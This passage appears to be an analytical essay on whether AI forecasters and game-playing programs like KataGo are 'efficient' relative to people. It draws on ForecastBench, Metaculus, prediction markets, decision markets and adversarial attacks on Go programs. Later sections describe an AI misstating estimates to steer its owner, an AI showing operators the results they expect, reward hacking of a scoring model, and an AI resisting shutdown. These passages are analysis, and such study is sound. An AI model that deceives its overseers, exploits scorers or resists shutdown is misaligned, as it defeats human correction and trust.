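ForecastBench's regular leaderboard avoids this problem because AI systems submit their forecasts before the events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several entries are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best entry, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, is also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms.

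The institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it must extrapolate to compare them with answers to newer questions. It plans a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

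The most serious objection to ForecastBench is that models can copy market prices. The benchmark shows forecasters the current market price for each question that comes from a platform, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), tests how much forecasters add to the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price forecasters had seen. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate (an error of 0.077 against 0.084), so some of the 442 may have improved slightly on the price they saw.

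On the benchmark's 0 to 100 scale, where always answering 50 percent scores 50, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' departures from it made their forecasts worse overall.

The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, where lower is better. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, so their lead suggests that they could predict some of the market's errors. But the sample is small, and some of the platforms use play money or no money, which gives traders less reason to correct mistakes.

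### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs forecasting contests on events that haven't happened yet and collects new human forecasts for each contest. Developers enter bots, which compete against a team of professional forecasters called Pros and can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team, then divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did.

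| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The jump in 2026 came sooner than Metaculus (2026) expected in February, when it projected that AI systems would pass the Pros around mid-2027. The latest result rests on 99 questions, and its interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which team was better. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still outscored every bot.

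An AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The cup covers only four months, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

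### Adding a worse forecast to a market price

Alur and colleagues ran a harder test on 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, asking about each market on five dates. Over these 1,610 questions, the market price scored 0.1106 and the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with 0.33 on the AI's forecast and 0.67 on the price, scored 0.106, better than either alone.

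These numbers fit the formula for w. With a difference of 0.0152 in the scores and a weight of 0.33, D must be about 0.045, so the AI and the price typically differed by 21 percentage points. The mix should then score

0.1106 − 0.33² × 0.045 = 0.1057.

Suppose the price of an event is 60 cents and the AI gives the event a 30 percent chance. The best estimate is 0.67 × 60 + 0.33 × 30, or about 50 percent, so an observer who sees both numbers can tell that the price is probably about 10 cents too high. If the price had already reflected everything in the AI's forecast, the forecast would have had no weight in the best estimate. The price was therefore not efficient relative to the combined information in the price and the forecast. An observer who relied on the AI alone would have done worse than the market.

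The 95 percent interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. The 1,610 questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because there are five about each market. The result is also based on 2025 prices. Toby Shevlane, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already use its forecasts when they trade. As more traders do this, prices will come to reflect what AI forecasts add, and the weight should shrink.

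People may still be able to forecast interest-rate decisions better than the market when an AI cannot. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions with the market's. The AI did no better than the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a single correct forecast is weak evidence, and Good Judgment chose the example.

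### Models that trade

A pricing error of a few cents may be too small to cover the cost of trading on it. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an American prediction market. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. On Polymarket, where the models could choose among all the markets instead of a fixed list, they lost 1.1 percent on average. The Polymarket test lasted about half as long, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Models that did more research didn't get better returns.

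A trader can lose money on good information by trusting it too much. In the example with a price of 60 cents, a share that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen costs 40 cents. The AI's estimate is that this share has a 70 percent chance of paying, and the pair's estimate is 50 percent, so buying it is a good bet by either estimate. A trader who trusts the AI's 70 percent and wants her money to grow as fast as possible over many such bets will stake half of it each time. Starting with $100, she would have $175 after a win or $50 after a loss. At the true odds of 50 percent, she wins half her bets, and a win followed by a loss leaves her with $87.50. In the long run she loses nearly all her money, although every bet has a positive expected profit.

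Zhang and colleagues limited each position to 15 percent of the account, which caps the loss on any one position, but several related bets can still lose together. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) treats forecasting and trading as separate skills and tests trading rules on fixed forecasts. Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past Kalshi trading in *PredictionMarketBench* and found that frequent, careless trades can lose money to fees and to contracts that expire worthless.

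Some AI forecasters have made money. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6 percent between June and early September 2026, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The larger gain could be luck. Someone making fair bets has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake by 55,000, but millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket. If enough of them repeatedly bet everything they had, a few would do as well by chance. The number of separate bets the developer won would be better evidence of skill than the final sum.

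### Probabilities that contradict each other

Researchers can't score forecasts against outcomes until they know the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues offered a way to score forecasts immediately. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning an election. If the model had to trade at its own probabilities, a trader could sell it two shares for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. She would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The paper measures how inconsistent a set of answers is by the profit such a trader could guarantee. Its checks cover several kinds of logically related questions, such as an event and its opposite, or one event that implies another.

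An observer who sees both answers can predict that their sum will be 20 points too high, but she can't tell which answer is wrong. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency can therefore help to rank models on questions that nobody can check for years, and the team released a set of questions that won't have answers until 2028.

The link between consistency and accuracy comes from comparing models that differ in general ability, so it doesn't mean that removing a model's contradictions would make its forecasts accurate. A model that answered 50 percent to every question and to its opposite would pass the consistency check perfectly, because each pair of answers sums to 100 percent, but its Brier score would be 0.25. Hedging can also preserve consistency, because moving both probabilities equally towards 50 percent doesn't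 change their sum.

### Putting together what several traders know

A market can also fail because its traders don't learn enough from one another's trades, as in the laboratory markets that Page and Siemroth studied. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* repeats this kind of experiment with language models as traders. Three models take turns trading a share that pays either 1 or 0. Each has part of the information, and together they have enough to know for certain what the share will pay.

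In the hardest version, the payoff depends on three facts, a, b and c. Each trader knows two of them, and the share pays 1 only if exactly two are true. All three are true, so the share is worthless. The first trader sees that b and c are true. If a is also true the share pays nothing, and if a is false it pays 1, so she values it at 0.5. She would have priced it at zero if b and c were both false, so the others learn from her price that at least one of them is true.

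The next trader sees that a and c are true and also arrives at 0.5. If c had been false, he would have worked out that b must be true and moved the price to 1. The last trader sees that a and b are true but can't see c. Because the price stayed at 0.5, she can conclude that c is true and the share is worth nothing.

In two easier versions, in which each trader knows one fact, the median final price of the correct outcome was near 1. It was 0.73 in a harder version and 0.5 in the hardest, which required the chain of reasoning above. A price of 0.5 gives an outsider no information. In April 2026, newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better on the easier versions but no better on the hardest. Fewer of their markets strongly favored the wrong outcome, and more stayed near 0.5. In experiments, people also seldom manage more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

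Markets with more capable models were less likely to end with a badly wrong price. Letting the models post messages made no measurable difference, since most revealed less in public than they wrote in their private notes. Anyone with all three facts could tell by counting them that a price of 0.5 was too high. A single system with all the facts therefore has an advantage over a market of equally capable systems that each have some of them.

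When forecasters share the same aim, simple averaging works better than trading. The best bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots beyond ten made the result worse. Alur and colleagues found that a language model that used its judgment to merge ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 of a plain average (lower is better), because it gave too much weight to outliers. Their supervising model, which ran new searches before merging the forecasts, improved the score to 0.1125.

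### Adding people to stronger systems

The weight w describes what a person's forecast could add if combined correctly with the AI's, but people who decide for themselves when to overrule a machine often combine the two badly. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, and many of the tasks weren't forecasts.

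Language models have also failed to make full use of human forecasts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast. The models became 17 to 28 percent more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts did better still. The models had either not moved their forecasts far enough towards the human median or moved them on the wrong questions.

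Alur and colleagues report a more encouraging result for a later system. On 76 ForecastBench questions from forecasting platforms, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without seeing the market price and 0.075 with it. Further mixing its forecasts with the price didn't improve the score, and they conclude that the price contains nothing their system lacks. But the 0.075 apparently comes from the version that had already seen the price, so the result instead shows that the system could use the information in the price and give it roughly the right weight. An efficient forecaster would have to do this with every human forecast it saw. With only 76 questions, though, the 95 percent interval for the price's weight in the mix runs from 0 to 0.58.

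No comparable test has established whether superforecasters would add anything to the AI systems that won places in the 2026 tournaments. Metaculus scored its two teams separately. Since the Pros did slightly better on the 99 shared questions, the best mix for those questions would have given their forecasts at least half the weight. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats his company's AI as another professional who helps improve his predictions, according to Hindustan Times. He thinks human judgment still has an advantage on questions about events years away.

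### The errors that people can still foresee

No AI system has shown epistemic efficiency relative to the best human forecasters on any broad set of questions. Current systems come closest on short-term numerical questions, where forecasters gain most from looking up a long record and calculating how often something happens. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions drawn from published data. The bots in Metaculus's spring tournament beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple choice. Each of these comparisons uses fewer than 70 questions.

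The 19-point gap in the table suggests that AI systems may be close to efficient relative to ordinary members of the public on a wider range of questions. The exception is people who know a relevant fact that the AI doesn't. *Tetlock Among the Machines* mentions that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can. Anyone who has read a result on such a page can foresee an error in the AI's forecast, just as the woman who counted her spoons could.

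AI systems have more trouble with conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, and that the institute's experts think the systems still trail superforecasters on them. Hardly any evidence exists about AI forecasts over decades, because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers.

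The clearest candidate for a foreseeable error is in forecasts of AI progress. The same essay argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are a famous set of very hard mathematical problems. If the bias is real, anyone who knows about it can foresee that the next such forecast will be too low, however good the forecaster is at other subjects. Experts at the institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

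Other experts think that forecasters have made one mistake rather than many, because all the abilities of AI systems tend to improve together. The sentences about digits of π that are true or false in blocks present the same difficulty, since one surprise can cause a long run of errors. Someone could test the two explanations by publishing a fixed correction now, such as doubling the odds of every forecast milestone, and scoring it on new questions. If the correction kept improving AI systems' forecasts, those forecasts would be inefficient on this subject relative to anyone who had read the correction.

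## Game-playing programs, and the step from estimates to actions

Forecasting contests test an AI system's estimates, but people worry about a superintelligence mainly because of what it might do. Yudkowsky uses the market comparison to claim that an observer can't find a better plan than the machine's, just as he can't find an error in its estimates. Markets support only the claim about estimates, because traders jointly produce a price but don't jointly choose a plan. Chess and Go programs choose moves, and they play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to test the claim about actions.

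### What a market cannot choose

Arbital's article on efficiency says that asset markets have no analogue of instrumental efficiency. Its example is spending $100 million to guarantee a liquid market, then using that market to design a thorium reactor. Suppose an engineer announces before trading starts how much her own design would be worth. If markets were efficient at choosing designs, the winning design would be worth at least that much unless she was wrong about hers. Traders can price an existing design, but someone has to think of it first, and nobody has worked out how to build a market that chooses designs efficiently.

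Markets come closest to taking the step from estimates to actions in a decision market, an idea that the economist Robin Hanson has promoted since the late 1990s. Suppose a company is considering whether to dismiss its chief executive. An exchange opens two markets in the company's shares. It cancels all trades in the first if she stays past a certain date, and all trades in the second if she leaves by then. A price of $54 in the first market and $50 in the second would mean that traders expect the company to be worth $4 a share more if she leaves than if she stays.

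A decision market compares only the options that somebody has listed, so it wouldn't have designed the reactor. Its prices can also be accurate and still give bad advice, because the decision itself reveals information. Suppose the shares will be worth $60 if the business is healthy and $40 if it is in trouble, with equal probability, and that dismissing the chief executive would add $5 in either case. The board knows the state of the business and the traders don't. Boards tend to dismiss people when things go badly, so say that this one does so in 80 percent of the troubled cases and 20 percent of the healthy ones. The fair prices are then

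if she leaves: 0.8 × $45 + 0.2 × $65 = $49

if she stays: 0.2 × $40 + 0.8 × $60 = $56.

Nobody can profit by correcting either price, but a board that followed the prices would keep her and lose $5 a share. The company could avoid this by making a small random fraction of such decisions by lot and counting only the trades in those cases. The prices would then be $55 and $50.

### Why corporations don't qualify

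Companies choose plans and compete for profit, but Arbital argues that economic theory does not predict that they are instrumentally efficient. If it did, anybody could get the best reactor people can imagine by writing a good enough contract and paying a corporation to fulfil it. Most companies don't even run internal prediction markets. Economic historians describe companies making obvious mistakes for years, and readers find these accounts much easier to believe than a claim that short-term share prices had a large, lasting, predictable error.

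A commenter on the article wondered why no company had adopted such methods and outcompeted the rest. Part of the answer may be that correcting a company's policy costs much more than correcting its share price. An investor who sees that a share is 10 percent too cheap can buy it immediately, but usually needs control of the company to change its policy. If a better policy would make the company worth 10 percent more, but the owners want 25 percent above the market price for control, the improvement isn't worth buying and the mistake continues.

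### Moves that look like mistakes

Arbital uses chess as its example instead of the market. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to her. She can explain its moves only by how likely they are to win the game, never by something like "it likes to move its pawn." *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about Magnus Carlsen's moves, although Stockfish can find better ones.

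An observer can use probability to work out how much a surprising move should make them doubt their own analysis. The figures below are invented, and in each row the observer notices 80 percent of real blunders.

| Who is watching whom | Moves that are blunders | Good moves the observer mistakes for blunders | Chance that a bad-looking move is a blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club player, a slightly better club player | 5% | 5% | 46% |
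| Club player, Carlsen | 0.1% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Stockfish, Carlsen | 0.1% | 0.01% | 89% |

The club player raises the same number of false alarms in the first two rows, but the rows differ in how rarely her opponent makes a real blunder.

The most famous surprising move by a game-playing program came from AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Some expert commentators thought move 37 of the second game was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that the move defied centuries of conventional wisdom and opened up strategies that Go players have studied since.

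### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

Someone who plays Carlsen can't say what he will do, but she can say that he will win. Chess ratings put a number on this. A player rated d points above his opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. With Carlsen at about 2840 and a club player at 1500, this comes to 0.9996. Now suppose that she can guess half of his moves. Her chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If she could guess them reliably, she could play as well as he does, so some ignorance of his moves comes with the difference in skill.

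Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for cases in which people can't search the options an agent will consider. Tic-tac-toe doesn't qualify, since a child can learn every line of play, but according to the article it would if the players could bribe or distract each other. The article compares people facing such an agent to someone in the tenth century trying to work out the limits of twentieth-century technology.

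Predicting that Carlsen will win requires knowing that he wants to win. A chess program's goal is certain because its developers chose it. People might not know a superintelligence's goal, and then they could predict only that it would achieve that goal. A market price differs from all of these because it has no goal, and an investor can predict neither its next move nor a winner.

### Improving on an engine's move

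Arbital's article does not call chess programs efficient relative to everyone. It says a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move than the program's. People could certainly improve on the programs' play in 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers. The amateurs apparently won because they were better at deciding which lines the computers should examine.

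Correspondence chess is the best place to look now for people who can improve on an engine's choices. Players have days for each move and are allowed to use engines. At the top level, nearly all games now end in draws. This would happen if people rarely found anything that their opponents' engines had missed, but it could also happen if both players improved on their engines, because perfect play probably leads to a draw. A long match between an engine and a person using the same engine, with equal computing time, would measure the person's contribution directly.

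People have also judged some positions better than engines. In a *fortress*, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can never break through. Engines have often evaluated such positions as a large advantage and moved pieces back and forth for dozens of moves, while a human player could see that nothing would change.

### Opposite verdicts on one position

A weak chess player can still catch an engine in an error. Nobody can check a superhuman program's answers against better ones, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that break simple logical rules. They found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards. For example, a board and its mirror image are equivalent if neither side has pawns or the right to castle.

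Suppose an engine gives White a 70 percent chance of winning in a position and a 40 percent chance in its mirror image. At least one answer is wrong, and the observer can't tell which. But she can average them. Whatever the right answer is, the squared error of 55 percent is lower than the average squared error of the two originals by

0.15² = 0.0225.

She has improved on a superhuman program's estimates without knowing how to play. She still can't tell from this which move to make, so it counts against the engine's epistemic efficiency and only indirectly against its play. Developers can also build the correction into the program. KataGo, the Go program that researchers have attacked most, by default averages its move suggestions over the board's rotations and reflections.

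### Beating KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores likely continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

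Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query freely, and learned only from its own side of the games. The first version won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

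They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small living group, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move on good home computers, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

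The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but professionals would beat the attacker, since even amateurs beat it easily.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and he won even after giving it nine free stones, a lead that would let a human professional beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

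KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighboring points, so the network can count a group's liberties by adding them up along the chain of stones. This works if the chain has no loops. On a ring, the count can go around and include the same liberties two or three times, so the network overestimates the group's safety. A correct method would take up more of the network, and large rings matter in perhaps fewer than one in a thousand games, so training did little to favor it. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right.

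### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this contest for another year and added two defenses. For one, they had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board. The table shows how often new attackers won.

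| Version of the program | Attack | Program's search (visits) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on rings, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on rings, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
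| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer's failure suggests that Wu's account of neighbors passing messages is incomplete. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself, since it then rarely meets positions that its own style doesn't produce.

The two defenses that included practice against attacks largely stopped the attacks they had trained on, and training against a known attack took far less computing power than finding it. One new attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defended versions may also be harder to exploit by hand. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's collection of games, includes a win by Pelrine over the December 2023 version, but that version was using a single visit. However, the attackers usually needed only a small fraction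 of the computing power used to train the defender.

The newest networks in these tests are from May 2024. KataGo's volunteers released a stronger, larger network in April 2026, and the percentages may not hold for it. Researchers still list the weakness as unsolved, for example in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). That paper also mentions ELF OpenGo, which has beaten top professionals but often mishandled ladders, a pattern beginners learn early.

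Work on other games gives similar evidence, though with weaker programs. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares card-game agents that play each other about evenly. Their results against an opponent trained to exploit them were 28 points apart, although the researchers trained that opponent only once for each agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people could beat trained agents in a fighting game fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing low kicks well.

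### Strength on average and strength against a searcher

Rock-paper-scissors shows why good average results don't protect a player from an opponent who learns his habits. Suppose he plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Against opponents who choose at random he breaks even, as he would if he played all three equally. But an opponent who notices his habit can play paper every time, winning 40 percent of the games and losing 30 percent. The player's *exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent can gain from him. Games against ordinary opponents don't reveal it.

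KataGo's weakness did it almost no harm in normal play because the dangerous positions hardly ever came up, but an attacker can create them in almost every game. An observer of ordinary games was therefore right to doubt his own judgment whenever a KataGo move looked bad, while someone who understood rings of stones could identify a bad move and explain why it was bad.

Short sellers correct a price by trading on its error, but nothing Pelrine did changed the program he was playing. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a plain-language account of the attacks, warns of a similar problem when one AI system scores another's work during training. If the scoring system has a blind spot, the system in training may learn to exploit it and earn high scores for the wrong behavior.

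In defense of the comparison, commenters on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* point out that a computer found the trick, using up to 14 percent of the computing power that had trained KataGo. One says that if he found a way to beat Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful whether he had beaten Carlsen himself. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it every day, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used either weakness before them. By this argument, KataGo was close to efficient relative to unaided people, and the attack shows only that it wasn't efficient relative to people with a large computer and a copy of the program.

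The definition allows this reply, but the reply makes efficiency less stable than the comparison suggests, because KataGo was no longer efficient relative to Pelrine once he had studied the attacker's games. The reply also limits how much comfort or alarm anyone can take from KataGo's case. People facing a superintelligence would presumably not have a frozen copy to practice on, though they might have something like one if developers test a model thoroughly before deploying it.

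Another reply is that people may have blind spots just as bad. In the discussion of *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, one commenter imagines playing the same professional millions of times, traveling back in time after each game so that the professional never remembers. Such an attacker might well find a mistake that the professional reliably makes. Others answer that a person who lost this way once or twice would work out what had gone wrong, whereas KataGo keeps losing the same way until somebody retrains it. Continued learning would help, although Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds show that learning from particular defeats can leave the general weakness in place.

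### Estimates that somebody chooses to give

Training gives chess and Go programs little incentive to misreport their chances of winning. KataGo's estimate, for example, comes from a part of its network trained to predict the game's result. An agent that talks to people and has plans may have such an incentive, because the estimates it states can affect whether its plans succeed.

Nobody chooses a market price to influence the people who read it. A trader can try to make a company look healthy by buying its shares, but she pays more than they are worth, and every other trader can profit by selling to her. A single agent faces no such penalty for a misleading statement unless somebody catches it, so its belief may be epistemically efficient while the number it announces is far off.

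An observer who knows what the agent wants can sometimes predict the direction of the misstatement. A used-car customer can foresee that the dealer's figure will be too high, even though the dealer knows the car's value better. Correcting for the misstatement is harder, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose an AI knows what share of a budget a project needs, and every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly what the project needs, and the AI wants him to spend 10 points more. If he believes its figures, it adds 10. If he learns to subtract 10, it adds 20, and exact figures soon carry no information.

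A cruder report can still be truthful. Suppose the AI says only whether the need is below or above 30 percent, and the owner spends the midpoint of that range, either 15 or 65 percent. When the need is exactly 30, the AI would like him to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the two. It prefers the lower amount when the need is below 30 and the higher amount when the need is above 30, so it reports truthfully. The owner's spending is right on average, but he loses most of the information the AI could have given him.

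This example assumes he knows exactly how their wishes differ. If he doesn't, he can't tell how much to discount. Arbital describes a version of the problem with a more capable AI, which works out what results its operators expect to see and arranges to show them those results. The better the AI is at choosing actions, the less likely its operators are to notice this by thinking about it, so they would do better to check its statements against things it doesn't control.

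### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another leading researcher in AI alignment, was the commenter who thought that Arbital had missed the point of the corporate analogy. He objected that efficiency is sufficient for most concerns about AI but necessary for almost none, and he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on epistemic efficiency. He thought that being smarter than people in every way was a real threshold only for how hard it would be for people to do anything useful.

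He also thought the comparison with corporations was worth keeping. A good method for making an organization pursue the right goals would probably help with AI, and vice versa. In his view, people reason better about AI when they picture an idealized corporation than an idealized human, and assuming the AI is smarter in every way even simplifies the safety problem. As a first step, he was willing to assume only something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

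Yudkowsky replied to Christiano, conceding that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. But he pointed to market prices and superhuman game-playing as precedents, and he counted efficiency among the properties that separate superintelligences from corporations. He added that an AI that was efficient in no domain would be irrelevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

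The Go results count against that last step. KataGo played at a superhuman level for years with a weakness that an amateur could exploit once somebody showed it to him. Yudkowsky could answer that KataGo chose moves nobody could improve on in nearly all the positions it faced. That answer is true, but it is a weaker claim than efficiency. It also supports Christiano, because an opponent who didn't know about the rings lost to KataGo as surely as to a program without the flaw.

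According to Arbital's account of advanced agents, efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient, "though not necessary," for an AI to use any tactic that a person can think of. A commenter on that account argues that the hardest problems may come at intermediate levels of power, when systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Arbital's example of an AI that resists being switched off fits this view. Such a system would need to know that it has an off switch and that it will fail to reach its goals if somebody uses it, and it would need to plan accordingly, but it could still lose at Go to someone who builds a ring.
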